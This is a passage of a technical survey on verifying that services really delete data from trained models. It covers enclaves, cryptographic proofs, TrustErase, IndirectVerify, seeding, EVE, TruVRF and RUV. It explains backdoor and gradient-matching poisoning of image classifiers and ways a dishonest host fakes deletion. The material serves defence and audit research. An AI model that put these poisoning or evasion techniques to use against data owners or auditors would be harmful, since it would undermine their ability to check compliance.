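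The widely used version of an enclave leaves only about 94 MB for applications, enough for some 23 million weights at four bytes each if nothing else needed space. The host therefore stores the data and sub-models outside the enclave, which keeps a random value for each sub-model to detect tampering. The enclave checks the earlier sub-models, so the owner only has to check that the final one matches its published code and produces the new predictions on test data. An additional auditor, also in an enclave, can monitor later predictions.

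The owner now has to trust Intel and the chip. Weng and colleagues exclude attacks that steal secret keys through side channels, such as patterns of memory access, and attacks that divert the program while it runs. These exclusions matter because the suspect keeps the machine in its own building.

### Cryptographic proofs of deletion

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, use mathematics in place of a trusted chip. Their main tool is a SNARK, a short proof that a computation is correct, which others can check without repeating the computation. The host and the users first agree on how to initialise the model, train it and delete data. After each round, the host publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model and one dataset. In a deletion round, it also has to prove three things to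 all users:

- It produced the new model with the agreed deletion method.
- The current dataset contains no record that anyone has ever had deleted.
- Every record on the previous list of deletions is still on the list.

Everyone who asked for a deletion also gets a proof that their record is not in the new dataset. This proof uses a hash chain, in which each code depends on the one before, so the host cannot change earlier records without being detected. Users who don't want to check every round can leave most of the checking to an auditor they trust.

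The security definition is a game. The host wins if it proves that it deleted a record in one round, the same record is in the dataset in a later round, and all proofs are still valid. The scheme is secure if no efficient host has more than a negligible chance of winning.

The proofs address Thudi and colleagues' argument by covering the procedure from the first model onwards. Training is deterministic, with any randomness coming from a fixed seed, so the host cannot choose convenient batches afterwards.

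But the proof is only as good as the deletion method that the parties agreed on. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented three methods. The first is retraining. The second, amnesiac unlearning, subtracts the updates that came directly from the deleted record:

w′ = w − Σ Δ(e, d*), summed over all passes e,

where Δ(e, d*) is the update from record d* in pass e. This leaves some influence behind, because the later updates started from weights that the record had already shifted. The third takes steps that increase the model's error on the record. A SNARK can be perfectly valid for any of the three, but only retraining rules out mark-only deletion in the committed model.

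Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol with linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, all on yes/no classification tasks. Proving deletion took little computation beyond what was needed to prove training. The training proof is the bigger obstacle. Xue and colleagues consider both the hardware and the cryptographic approach difficult to scale.

A narrower proof can be cheaper. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, propose a system called VerFU for federations of devices such as cars and cameras, with a drone-assisted server. Each device commits to a special hash of every update it sends. Multiplying the hashes of two updates gives the hash of their sum,

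h(u) · h(v) = h(u + v),

so a departing device can check whether the server has taken its updates out of the total without seeing anyone else's. VerFU assumes that the server trains honestly and cheats only on deletions. It also has the same weakness as amnesiac unlearning, since the remaining devices computed their updates from models that the departed device had helped to shape.

### An authority with a hidden key

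Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustErase*, have a trusted authority check the deletion. They leave an existing image model unchanged and add a small set of extra weights,

ΔW = B · C · A.

C is a small random matrix called a passport. Each thing the model may have to forget, such as a class of pictures, has a different passport. The host trains the matrices A and B to suppress a class whenever its passport is in place. Later, the host can make the model "forget" the class at once by switching passports, without any data or retraining.

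Before releasing the model, the host splits C into two factors and merges them with B and A. Outsiders see only the resulting matrices, B′ and A′. An authority that has the original A and B can recover the passport from them:

Ĉ = B⁺ · B′ · A′ · A⁺,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of division for matrices that have no ordinary inverse. If Ĉ is close enough to the passport that the host says it used, the authority certifies the model.

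Hendrix and colleagues report that TrustErase matched or exceeded leading unlearning methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The authority's check establishes only which passport is in the model, although they describe the deletions as "provably compliant". The host trained A and B on the data that the model is supposed to forget, so the result differs from a model that never had that data. A host that kept the other passports could switch the knowledge back on. Somebody also has to anticipate the deletion during training, which is easier for a class of pictures than for one customer's 100 photos.

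### What the proofs leave uncovered

Even a perfect proof applies only to one model and one list of data. The host could prove deletion for that model and use another to answer customers. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem to separate research on proving that a prediction came from a particular model. Weng and colleagues cover predictions, but only in a service that their enclave supervises.

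The host may also have copied the old model before the deletion, for internal use or for a different product. A proof that one computation took place can't rule out others. Only an inspection of the host's other systems could find the copy, and it could miss one stored elsewhere.

Copies of the data cause a different problem. In the protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues, each record includes an identifier for the user who supplied it. If the host added a deleted photo again under an invented user's name, it would count as a new record. A public log of all additions could expose the copy, but copies can also be innocent, for instance if the owner's sister uploaded the same family pictures. Xue and colleagues warn that when the data contains duplicates, a host can fully comply with a deletion request and still retain equivalent information.

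### Should only the outputs count?

In the position paper *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay argue that the field should stop using the retrained model as its standard. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a guarantee that it won't reveal private information about her over one that never trained on her data but may reveal such information.

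Their definition sets two limits on the model's answers:

P(the answer meets a chosen standard, on retained data) ≥ 1 − α
P(the answer fails that standard, on forgotten data) ≥ β

(These are not the false accusation rate and miss rate of a deletion test, which have the same symbols.) The standard could be that the answer includes the correct label. Anyone with labelled test examples can check the limits without a retrained model for comparison or a training record that the host might have forged. Filtering the outputs and changing the weights are both permissible ways to meet the limits.

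One of their arguments is that similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image models, which changed the weights by at most 2% overall but reduced accuracy by 12% to 82%. This is a good reason to distrust approximate methods that guarantee only weights close to the retrained ones, but not to distrust retraining itself or a proof that it took place.

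They also infer from the theorem by Thudi and colleagues that a host can always fabricate a convincing record. This inference is too strong, because the theorem assumes the host can choose the batch size and draw new data without limit. The theorem also allows a small error at each step, and Suliman and colleagues found that this error usually makes the known forgeries detectable.

Their strongest evidence is that a retrained model can still do what people wanted to prevent. An image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures drew SpongeBob SquarePants on request. In another test, retraining reduced a model's accuracy on forgotten ImageNet pictures from 84% to 33%. But when the model could give a set of likely labels, the correct one was in the set almost as often as before. A copyright holder or the victim of a privacy leak may well care about the output, which deleting data may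 not change.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on a retrained model generally cannot be audited, and replaces them with a statistical test of the model's outputs. It proves that a model that passes this test and remains useful enough is also approximately unlearned under the retraining-based definitions.

Alkhatib and colleagues themselves raise the best objection to the position paper, which is that data-protection rights mainly concern the processing of data, not outputs. Someone who invokes Article 17 wants the host to stop using her photos. Under a limit on outputs, a host that deleted nothing passes if its model gets enough of her pictures wrong. An honest host can fail, as the retrained ImageNet model would if the rule required wrong labels on 90% of the forgotten pictures. A photo service that has deleted all her photos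 will still recognise her dog. To meet the limit, it would have to teach the model to get her dog wrong, and it would probably need to keep pictures of the dog to do so.

Alkhatib and colleagues answer that unlearning has purposes beyond the GDPR, such as removing bias or toxic content, and that research on the weights should continue alongside output control. They concede that their guarantees can fail when someone deliberately probes the forgotten data, because the questions then differ from those in the test, though they expect newer statistical methods to help. Even if a guarantee held up under such probing, the owner of the 100 photos would know only how the model answers, not whether it still depends on her pictures, just as when the yellow square stopped working.

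## 2024 to 2026: testing on samples the host was never told about

From a deletion request, the host learns which photos the owner wants removed. If she checks the deletion with a backdoor or membership inference, the host can also predict her queries, because she will use the same photos or new pictures with the same mark. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the host can then change the answers she will look at and skip the deletion. In the paper's trials, quick fine-tuning was enough to pass both kinds of test. The backdoor stopped working and membership inference gradually became unable to detect the owner's samples, with almost no loss of accuracy.

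Their own scheme, IndirectVerify, tests the host on a sample that is not in the deletion request. Suppose the owner of the 100 photos keeps one more picture of her dog at home. Before she uploads the 100 photos, she changes their pixels too slightly for anyone to see and leaves the labels correct. A model that trains on these photos will mistake the picture at home for a cat. Later she asks the host to delete the 100 photos and submits the picture from home. If the host has retrained without the photos, the service answers "dog". If it still answers "cat", she concludes that the photos still influence the model.

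Xu and colleagues call the uploaded photos *trigger samples*, although they carry no backdoor trigger, and the picture kept at home the *reaction sample*. The host sees the trigger samples in both the upload and the deletion request, but it sees the reaction sample only as one query among many, with no yellow square to identify it.

### Making one photo depend on others

The owner finds the right pixel changes by *gradient matching*. She looks for changes Δᵢ to her p photos that make two gradients point the same way:

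∇ℓ(x_t, wrong label) ≈ (1/p) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, correct label)

The left side shows how the weights would move if the host trained on the reaction sample x_t with the label "cat". The right side shows how they move when it trains on her altered photos with their correct labels. If the two agree, every step that teaches the model her photos also teaches it the mistake. The lengths of gradients vary a lot during training, so she compares only their directions and minimises

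1 − ⟨Φ, Ψ⟩ / (‖Φ‖ · ‖Ψ‖),

where Φ is the left side and Ψ the right side. The result is 0 when the directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles. She has to know the architecture of the host's model, but not its starting weights, learning rate or batch size. If she lacks the computing power, a third party she trusts can do the calculation.

To explain why deleting the photos should undo the mistake, Xu and colleagues use an *influence function*, which estimates without retraining how the loss on one example would change if certain training data had been absent. The argument has three steps:

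1. Give the trigger samples a little extra weight, ε, in training. The trained weights θ then shift slightly.
2. Training ends where the slope of the average loss is zero, both with and without the extra weight. Comparing the two end points gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · g_u. Here g_u is the sum of the gradients on the trigger samples, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average loss curves around the trained weights.
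3. Leaving the samples out amounts to setting ε to −1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The loss on the reaction sample therefore changes by about

Δℓ ≈ (1/n) · g_tᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_u,

where g_t is the gradient on the reaction sample with its correct label. (The paper prints a minus sign in front, but its own preceding steps give a plus.) If Δℓ is negative, the model does better on the reaction sample without the trigger samples. The owner wants Δℓ to be strongly negative. Gradient matching works towards this because photos that pull the model towards "cat" usually pull it away from "dog".

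The derivation assumes that the average loss is strongly convex, roughly a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss generally doesn't have this shape, and the paper's trials show that this may matter. The researchers took five handwritten digits that a simple model had misread and used the formula to find the most harmful training example for each. One was a 5 that the model took for a 6, and the harmful examples were badly written 5s that look like 6s. Retraining the model without a digit's most harmful example made it read that digit correctly, while removing a random example made no difference.

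On CIFAR-10 images with a larger network, removing the examples the formula picked out did not lower the loss. Xu and colleagues suggest that the dataset may contain no such abnormal examples, or that the convexity assumption fails. They therefore create harmful examples by gradient matching instead of searching for natural ones. For realistic networks, the formula explains the idea, but the evidence that the idea works comes from experiments.

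### One picture, one verdict

The main experiments covered five image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and two networks, VGG and ResNet. The researchers chose a test picture, altered 5% of the training data to make the model misclassify it, and deleted the altered data by retraining from scratch. The model misclassified every reaction sample before the deletion and classified them all correctly afterwards. Altering between 1% and 4% of the data hardly affected general accuracy. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy changed by less than 0.01%.

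IndirectVerify also withstood the two kinds of fine-tuning that had defeated the older tests. The host changed its answers about the photos in the request, but the model still gave the reaction sample the wrong label, so the test still indicated that nothing had been deleted.

The amount of data may be a problem for small owners. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is 2,500 pictures. At that rate, 100 photos would be enough only for a service with at most 2,000 pictures. In the 2020 trials, by contrast, a single owner got a good backdoor test from 100 marked digits. A hospital that supplies a large part of a model's data could use IndirectVerify more easily than a customer of a big photo service.

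The verdict also depends on a single yes-or-no answer. The 2020 test counted hits in 30 queries and calculated the risk of each kind of error, but Xu and colleagues leave hypothesis testing to future work. Suppose honestly retrained models misread one in ten pictures of the kind she chose. With one reaction sample, she would falsely accuse an honest host 10% of the time. If she used three and accused the host only when all three stayed wrong, the rate would drop to 0.1%, provided the errors are independent. But the same photos would then have to cause three separate mistakes.

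The opposite error is harder to control, because any good model should also answer "dog". A host could correct the mistake by accident while improving its model for unrelated reasons. It could also use a method that erases hidden signals without finding them. Keeping the test picture secret protects the owner only from a host that needs to know which answer to change.

It is also unclear how secret the picture is. Xu and colleagues argue that the host cannot work back from the trigger samples to the reaction sample, because different reaction samples lead to different trigger samples and not every set of photos is a set of trigger samples. But these two properties do not make a process hard to reverse. Doubling a whole number has both, since different numbers have different doubles and no odd number is a double, yet anyone can reverse it by halving. Secrecy depends on how much work the reversal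 takes, which Xu and colleagues do not measure.

### Tying the signal to genuine photos

Keeping the test picture secret does not answer the objection in *SMS* that approximate unlearning can remove backdoored samples much faster than genuine ones. IndirectVerify is less exposed to this objection than a backdoor made from a yellow square and the label "teapot", because its trigger samples are real photos with correct labels. But the model misclassifies the secret picture because of faint pixel changes in those photos, and it could lose the effect of those changes while keeping what it learned from the rest of each photo.

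The seeds in *SMS*, which the model learns to reconstruct along with the genuine photos, are meant to tie the signal to the photos themselves. The host trains one network with two outputs, a label and a reconstruction, which share most of their layers. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

a₁ · L(label) + a₂ · L(reconstruction),

and sets the weights a₁ and a₂ so that neither task spoils the other. It must also return the reconstruction when she queries the model, so that her classifier can look for the seed.

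Seeding starts with the data, but like the entangled watermarks of 2020, it also needs an extra term in the training objective. A company that scrapes pictures from the web has no reason to add this term, but a hospital network that wants to reassure its members might. The network would lose no accuracy by doing so, since accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets with the second task, for instance from 89.25% to 89.57% on CIFAR10.

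In the main trials, 0.6% of the training data carried seeds (300 pictures for CIFAR10). CelebA contains photos of celebrities' faces, which the model sorted by gender. The last column shows how often membership inference identified the samples as training data before and after a deletion with sharded training.

| Dataset | Seed recognised before deletion | Seed recognised after retraining | Another seed mistaken for hers, before deletion | Membership inference |
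|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% | 63.9% → 57.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 97.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 77.4% → 68.4% |
| CelebA | 95.4% | 2.1% | 9.2% | 58.4% → 53.9% |

Membership inference results shifted in the right direction each time, but so slightly that an owner could hardly base an accusation on them. The seeds gave a clear result. They also disappeared under two approximate unlearning methods.

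The owner can also test part of her data. If she wants only ten of her 100 photos deleted, she can give those ten one seed and the rest another.

Even the faintest seeds can support a good test if the owner counts over many photos, as in the 2020 scheme. The classifier recognised only about two-thirds of these seeds and mistook another seed for the owner's 13% of the time. With 30 photos and a false accusation rate of at most 0.001, she would accuse the host if the classifier recognised at least 11 seeds. A host that had deleted nothing would then escape accusation only about three times in 10,000, assuming the classifier's errors are independent.

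This calculation covers a host that ignores the request. But the owner tests the same seeded photos that she named in the request, a weakness that IndirectVerify removes. The host therefore knows which inputs to expect, and it also controls the reconstruction. *SMS* suggests that hiding the seed better, for example in a picture's texture, might bind it more closely to the normal features, but does not test this.

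### A signal that appears after deletion

In every test so far, the sign of deletion is that a trigger stops working, a mistake goes away or a seed disappears. Further training, pruning and backdoor removal can have the same effect. Xue and colleagues describe a design called DuplexGuard in which deletion switches a backdoor on. The owner links the data she may want deleted to a second set of samples with a backdoor, which stays inactive until the host removes the first set from the model. Routine maintenance can easily weaken a backdoor but is much less likely to switch one on. The owner still has to plant both sets before training.

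*EVE* produces a signal that appears after deletion and needs no preparation before training. It puts the signal in the deletion request:

1. The owner picks some target pictures that the model has never trained on and that it labels correctly with high confidence. She tells nobody which pictures they are.
2. She makes copies of the photos she wants deleted and changes their pixels slightly, so that unlearning these copies will also make the model mislabel the targets.
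3. She sends the altered copies with her request, and the host runs an agreed unlearning method on them.
4. She queries the target pictures. If the model now gets them wrong, the host has acted on her request.

The pixel changes δᵢ again come from gradient matching, but this time they steer the unlearning, not the training:

Σ ∇L_u(target picture, wrong label) ≈ Σ ∇L_u(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ),

where L_u is the loss function of the agreed unlearning method and yᵢ is the label of photo xᵢ. Earlier work on gradient matching started from random changes and tried again up to ten times if the result was poor. That did not reliably work here, so *EVE* treats the changes as parameters and improves them step by step, while a limit on how far any pixel may move keeps the copies close to the originals. A looser limit makes the signal stronger and the alteration easier to notice.

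Somebody whose pictures a scraper collected years ago could use this test, as long as she still has copies of them.

### What the request-time trials measured

The researchers deleted 2% of the data on three datasets and 0.6% on CelebA. For STL-10, a small collection of photographs, 2% is 100 pictures. They compared the method with the backdoor test by Hu and colleagues. The last column is the difference between training a model with that test and without any test.

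| Dataset | Targets mislabelled after deletion | Model accuracy before and after | Time for the altered request and deletion | Extra time with the backdoor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 98.91% → 97.69% | 12.8 s | 4 s |
| CIFAR10 | 100% | 79.98% → 79.35% | 3.9 s | 14 s |
| STL-10 | 100% | 67.27% → 67.17% | 3.4 s | 54 s |
| CelebA | 100% | 96.24% → 95.84% | 7.5 s | 49 s |

*EVE* reports that its method is up to 160 times faster than the backdoor test. That figure includes the full training of the model in the backdoor test's time, although the host has to train its model anyway. If only the extra time is counted, the method is about 16 times faster on STL-10 and slower than the backdoor test on MNIST.

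The signal appeared with all three approximate unlearning methods tested, even when the host processed other people's deletions in the same batch. When the batch contained as many samples from others as from the owner, the model still mislabelled every target, though its general accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 79.4% to 75.8%. Ordinary further training on the altered copies did not produce the signal, so a host that used them only as new data would not pass the test by accident.

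The statistics reverse the roles of the 2020 test. There, the owner presumed that the host had deleted the data until the hits proved otherwise. Here, she presumes that it has not, and the host has to produce the signal. If r is the share of her m targets that the model gets wrong and K is the number of labels, she accepts the deletion when

√(m − 1) · (r − (K − 1)/K) > t · √(r − r²),

where t is a critical value that depends on how certain she wants to be. The term (K − 1)/K is the error rate of random guessing, for example 90% with ten labels.

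The formula fails when every target is wrong, which happened in every trial. The right side is then zero, so the condition holds at any level of certainty. An exact calculation gives a more cautious result. With ten labels, a model that guesses at random gets all 30 targets wrong about 4% of the time, and it takes 66 targets to bring this below one in 1,000. With two labels, ten targets are enough.

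But random guessing is an odd standard for this purpose, because a host that ignored the request is still running the model that labelled the targets correctly. Even a few new errors from that model would be hard to explain, so the test is better at detecting such a host than its statistics suggest.

### When an honest host fails

*EVE* assumes that the host trained the model honestly and cheats only after the request, by suppressing certain outputs. It assumes the host won't imitate a real unlearning update, because that would take a lot of effort for little gain. It also assumes that the host and the owner together choose an approximate unlearning method.

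Because of the last condition, a host that retrains from scratch, the most thorough form of deletion, would fail the test. It leaves the photos out, so it never computes anything with the altered copies. Its new model should still label the targets correctly, and the owner would conclude that the host had ignored her request. A host that looked up the original photos in its own database and unlearned those would probably fail too, because the signal is only in the altered copies.

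The owner also needs the model's gradients to calculate the changes. If she can only send queries, *EVE* suggests that she first build a replica of the model from its answers, which is a known attack on commercial services. The host has a legitimate reason to refuse altered copies, because they are meant to make its model err. Huang and colleagues, whom the paper cites, have studied malicious deletion requests that destroy a model's accuracy. A careful host might screen requests for such tampering and filter out the owner's signal too.

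Even a clear signal shows only that the host ran an update of the agreed kind on the copies. The method determines how much of the photos' influence that update removed, and the trials measured only mislabelled targets, accuracy and running time.

### How the three designs compare

| | IndirectVerify | Seeds | Altered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays secret | The test picture | The seed, but not the photos she will test | The test pictures |
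| Link to the genuine photos | Faint changes to the photos, with correct labels | A seed in each photo, which the model learns together with the photo | Faint changes to copies, long after training |
| What the host has to do | Train as usual | Train a second task and return reconstructions | Run an agreed approximate method on the altered copies |
| Hostile hosts in the trials | Two known kinds of fine-tuning, both aimed at older tests | None | None |

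The differences between the designs matter most when the host neither complies with the deletion request nor ignores it. The next table shows each design's expected verdict. Only some of these cases have been tested.

| What the host did | IndirectVerify | Seeds | Altered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the photos | Passes | Passes | Fails, although it is honest |
| Ran an approximate unlearning method | Unknown | Passes | Passes, if it is the agreed method |
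| Nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Changed only its answers about the photos in the request | Fails | Can pass | Fails |
| Removed hidden signals from the whole model and kept the rest | Can pass | Can pass | Fails |

The altered request does best against mark-only deletion, in the last row, because there is no old mark to remove, but it also leads to the false accusation in the first row. An owner could reduce that risk by asking the host beforehand whether it intends to retrain, and using a different test if so.

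She could also combine designs, for instance by putting seeds in her photos and keeping a reaction sample at home. The host would then have to deal with two signals, one in the photos and one in a picture it doesn't know about. None of the three papers measured its scheme together with, or against, either of the others, so it is an open question whether one set of faint pixel changes can carry both signals.

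None of them tried an adaptive host either, one that knows how the test works and adjusts to it. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) class IndirectVerify and seeding among the methods that need preparation before or during training, in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*. Their trials of deceptive hosts, from November 2026, focused mainly on tests that need no such preparation and included none of these three designs.

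## 2024 to 2026: looking inside the model instead of at its answers

IndirectVerify, seeds and altered requests all end with a query to the host's service, and the host computes the reply. Even with Xu and colleagues' secret reaction sample, the verifier must assume that the model produced the answer normally. From 2024 on, other researchers looked for evidence inside the model, in its weights or its *internal representations* (the lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer).

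Even when the host is honest, a tester can learn little about a deletion from the model's answers. Zhou and colleagues deleted a tenth of the CIFAR10 training pictures by retraining the network from scratch without them. The network had labelled 98.9% of the deleted pictures correctly before, and it still labelled 92.5% correctly afterwards, because it had learned the same categories from the remaining pictures. A test based on answers has to detect differences this small in numbers that the host controls.

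Zhou and colleagues also prove that a cleverer statistic cannot solve this problem. Suppose a verifier asks T questions, and each answer from a dishonest host differs from a properly unlearned model's by at most ε in total variation distance. The chances that she accepts the one and the other can then differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

With ε = 0.1% and 100 questions, the difference is 9.5 percentage points. If the answers have the same distribution, the difference is zero, whatever is calculated from them. In the trials, tests based on answers accepted about 97% of deceptive submissions whose internal representations had not changed.

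Even when the host is honest, a model's internals can retain traces of deleted data that its answers don't reveal. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) found that approximate unlearning can pass the usual checks on answers and still leave significant traces of the deleted records in a model's inner layers. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied vertical federated learning, where organisations hold different information about the same people. They found that a simple classifier reading the internal representations could still recover the "forgotten" labels with high accuracy. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues) shows that a model can get almost all the deleted data wrong while its internal features stay the same.

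### How strongly a model reacts to familiar pictures

*TruVRF*, first posted in August 2024, is for companies that collect data from many people and sell it to several hosts. Their contracts oblige each host to hand over a copy of its model before and after a deletion. The data company acts as the verifier, and it may face three types of dishonest host:

- A *neglecting server* ignores the request.
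- A *lazy server* deletes only part of the requested data.
- A *deceiving server* deletes the same number of other samples from the same class and keeps the ones it should have deleted.

To tell these apart from an honest host, the verifier trains the submitted model a little further on some chosen pictures and measures how far the weights move. The *model sensitivity* is

S = Σ |θ − θ′| / η, summed over all weights,

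where θ is a weight before this extra training, θ′ the same weight afterwards and η the learning rate. After a single training step, S is simply the sum of the absolute gradients. A model that already knows the pictures has little left to learn from them, so its weights hardly move. Unfamiliar pictures move them further. *TruVRF* turns this into one check for each type of host:

| Dishonest host | What the verifier compares | Sign of cheating | Result in the trials |
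|---|---|---|---|
| Neglecting | Sensitivity to the requested class in the old and new models | It has changed by less than about 1% | Over 90% of verdicts correct on average |
| Lazy | The rise in sensitivity and the rise expected for each deleted picture | The estimated number of deletions is too low | Estimates off by 4.8% to 8.2% on average |
| Deceiving | The new model's sensitivity to the requested pictures and to test pictures | It is clearly lower for the requested pictures | About 90% of verdicts correct on average |

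For the estimate in the middle row, the verifier trains its own models on, for example, 100, 200 and up to 1,000 pictures of dogs. Sensitivity falls roughly in a straight line as the number of pictures grows. If every 100 missing pictures add 2 units and the host's new model shows a rise of 15, the host has deleted about 750 pictures, which would show that a host told to delete 1,000 had not deleted them all. In one trial, the host removed 150 pictures from each of three categories, and the verifier estimated 142.

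None of these checks needs a mark, so they also work on data released years ago. They are also quick. Measuring sensitivity for 1,500 pictures took 52 seconds, while a membership inference test took 8,110 seconds, mostly to train comparison models.

But one wrong verdict in ten is far too many to support an accusation. *TruVRF* also assumes that the host won't submit a fake model. Adding noise to the weights or pruning them changed the sensitivity by less than 4%, which suggests that the checks would survive routine maintenance, but doesn't show how well they would withstand changes designed to defeat them.

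### Recovering the pictures from the weights

In *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, Xu and colleagues propose a more direct test that also needs no change to the data beforehand. A trusted third party tries to reconstruct training pictures from the model's weights before and after the deletion. If a picture can be reconstructed both times, the model has evidently kept it.

A recognisable reconstruction of the owner's dog after the deletion would be very strong evidence that the photo still influences the model, and much easier to explain to a judge than a hit rate. A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence that the influence is gone, because the model may still depend on a picture that nobody can recover from it. The experiments used small image collections, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a service with millions of photos.

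Xu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on relabelled samples does not make it forget them. *TruVRF* tested approximate unlearning in this way, giving the deleted pictures random wrong labels and continuing training, and it counts a host that does this as honest. The two papers therefore disagree about what the verifier should accept, which is a separate question from how well it can detect cheating.

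### Four measures of change

Zhou and colleagues developed Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), which they published in November 2026. The verifier runs the same photos through the old model and the new one and compares the internal representations. For each photo, RUV measures four kinds of change:

1. **Activation pattern.** The verifier notes which numbers in the representation are positive and which tenth of them are largest in size, then checks how far these two sets have changed.
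2. **Position.** If z is the photo's representation in the old model and z′ in the new one, the shift is 1 − (z · z′) / (‖z‖ · ‖z′‖). It is 0 if both point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.
3. **Neighbours.** The verifier finds the ten reference photos whose representations are most similar to this one in each model, and checks how many are the same.
4. **Support.** She measures how close the photo lies to the nearest reference photo with the same label and ranks that closeness against the other reference photos. A drop in rank suggests that the photo no longer fits in so well.

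The activation pattern and the neighbours are sets, so RUV compares two versions of each by their overlap, which is the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both versions. If six of ten neighbours stay the same, the two lists contain 14 distinct photos and the overlap is 6/14, or 43%.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish class requests, which cover every picture of one category or person, from sample requests, which cover individual pictures. None of the four measures is enough alone, especially for sample requests:

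| Measure | Correct verdicts, class requests | Correct verdicts, sample requests |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern only | 83.8% | 71.4% |
| Position only | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| Neighbours only | 91.6% | 84.8% |
| Support only | 89.4% | 70.2% |
| All four together | 99.1% | 95.7% |

The best layers to inspect also depend on the deletion request. For a request to delete a class, RUV uses the last representation before the network outputs a label, where pictures of the same class lie close together. For requests to delete individual pictures, it averages over the earlier layers, because what a network memorises about one picture can be spread across many layers. Using only the last representation for these requests reduced accuracy from 95.7% to 74.2%.

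### Separating deletion from ordinary change

Any further training shifts the internal representations of all photos somewhat. The verifier therefore also measures an equal number of photos that the host was allowed to keep. For sample requests, these *matched retained samples* come from the same classes as the deleted ones, so that she compares dogs with dogs. For each measure, she calculates the gap

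G = average change of the requested photos − average change of the retained photos.

A change that affects both groups equally cancels out. Without the retained samples, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for class requests and from 95.7% to 77.4% for sample requests.

Zhou and colleagues also tried three updates that change a model without honouring the request:

| What the host did | Rejected, class requests | Rejected, sample requests |
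|---|---|---|
| Continued training on all the data | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| Deleted the same number of other samples | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Trained further on the requested photos with correct labels | 96.8% | 92.9% |

*TruVRF* calls a server that deletes other samples a deceiving server. In the last row, the host changed how the model represents exactly the photos in the request, but in a way that strengthened what the model had learned from them. RUV still rejected most of these models, so it responds to more than whether the representations of those photos changed.

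### Two measures have to agree

Two groups of photos will always differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the verifier shuffles the labels "requested" and "retained" among the photos 1,000 times. The group sizes stay the same, and for sample requests so does the mix of classes. After each shuffle she recalculates all four gaps. She then expresses each real gap as a number of standard deviations:

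Z = (G − average gap after shuffling) / standard deviation of the gaps after shuffling.

She accepts the deletion if the second-largest of the four real values is above a cut-off, which she sets so that the second-largest value exceeds it in only about 5% of the shuffles.

Suppose the cut-off is 1.3. If the four values are 2.6, 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the second-largest is 2.1 and she accepts. If they are 3.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, she rejects, even though 3.5 is the highest value in either example. The second-largest value exceeds the cut-off only if at least two measures do, so one odd result isn't enough for her to accept. Unlearning methods leave different traces, so the rule doesn't require all four measures to exceed the cut-off. Relying on the largest value gave 94.5% correct verdicts for class requests and 90.1% for sample requests. Requiring all four measures to exceed the cut-off gave 91.9%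 and 86.4%.

The four measures are related, because a photo that moves a long way will probably get new neighbours. So the verifier applies each shuffle to all four at once to measure how often two of them agree by chance. Shuffling them separately lowered accuracy to 96.4% and 92.5%.

As with the altered request, the host must prove the deletion, so the 5% limits the miss rate, not the rate of false accusations. The guarantee holds only if requested and retained photos would behave alike when the host has done nothing specific to the request. That is plausible for a sample request, where both groups contain dogs, but less certain for a class request, where the retained photos must come from other classes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers alone do not make the groups comparable.

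### How often the verdict was right

The main trials covered CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and FaceScrub, a collection of face photos labelled by person. The host deleted data by full retraining, sharded retraining or one of four approximate methods. RUV accepted 98.9% of these deletions for class requests and 94.9% for sample requests. It rejected 99.5% of the deceptive submissions for class requests and 99.8% for sample requests.

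An honest host thus failed about 1% of the time after a request to delete a class and 5% after a request to delete individual pictures. The 5% rate is 50 times the 0.1% limit in the 2020 backdoor test. Even full retraining failed 4% of the time after requests to delete individual pictures. A regulator could use such a result to open an inquiry, but probably not to impose a fine.

The high rejection rates are less impressive because the deceptive models had the same internal representations as before, which a verifier with access to both models could have detected with a simple comparison. The three updates in the previous table are a harder test, and RUV did slightly worse on them.

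Zhou and colleagues ran *TruVRF* on the same submissions:

| | RUV | *TruVRF* |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining accepted (sample requests) | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Sharded retraining accepted (sample requests) | 95.6% | 86.8% |
| Approximate unlearning accepted (sample requests) | 94.5% | 81.0% |
| Deceptive submissions rejected (sample requests) | 99.8% | 79.6% |
| Deceptive submissions rejected (class requests) | 99.5% | 15.7% |
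| Time for one audit | 4.4 s | 91.2 s |

The 15.7% has a mathematical explanation. In the usual loss function for classifiers, the gradient with respect to the scores for each label is

p − y,

where p stands for the probabilities that the model gives the labels and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The network computes all its other gradients from this difference. If the model's final answers change, its sensitivity changes too, even when everything before the answers has stayed the same. *TruVRF* examines the weights but is still partly a test of answers. In fairness, its designers had in mind hosts that ignore or distort a request, not hosts that disguise the answers.

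### When the host deletes only part of the data

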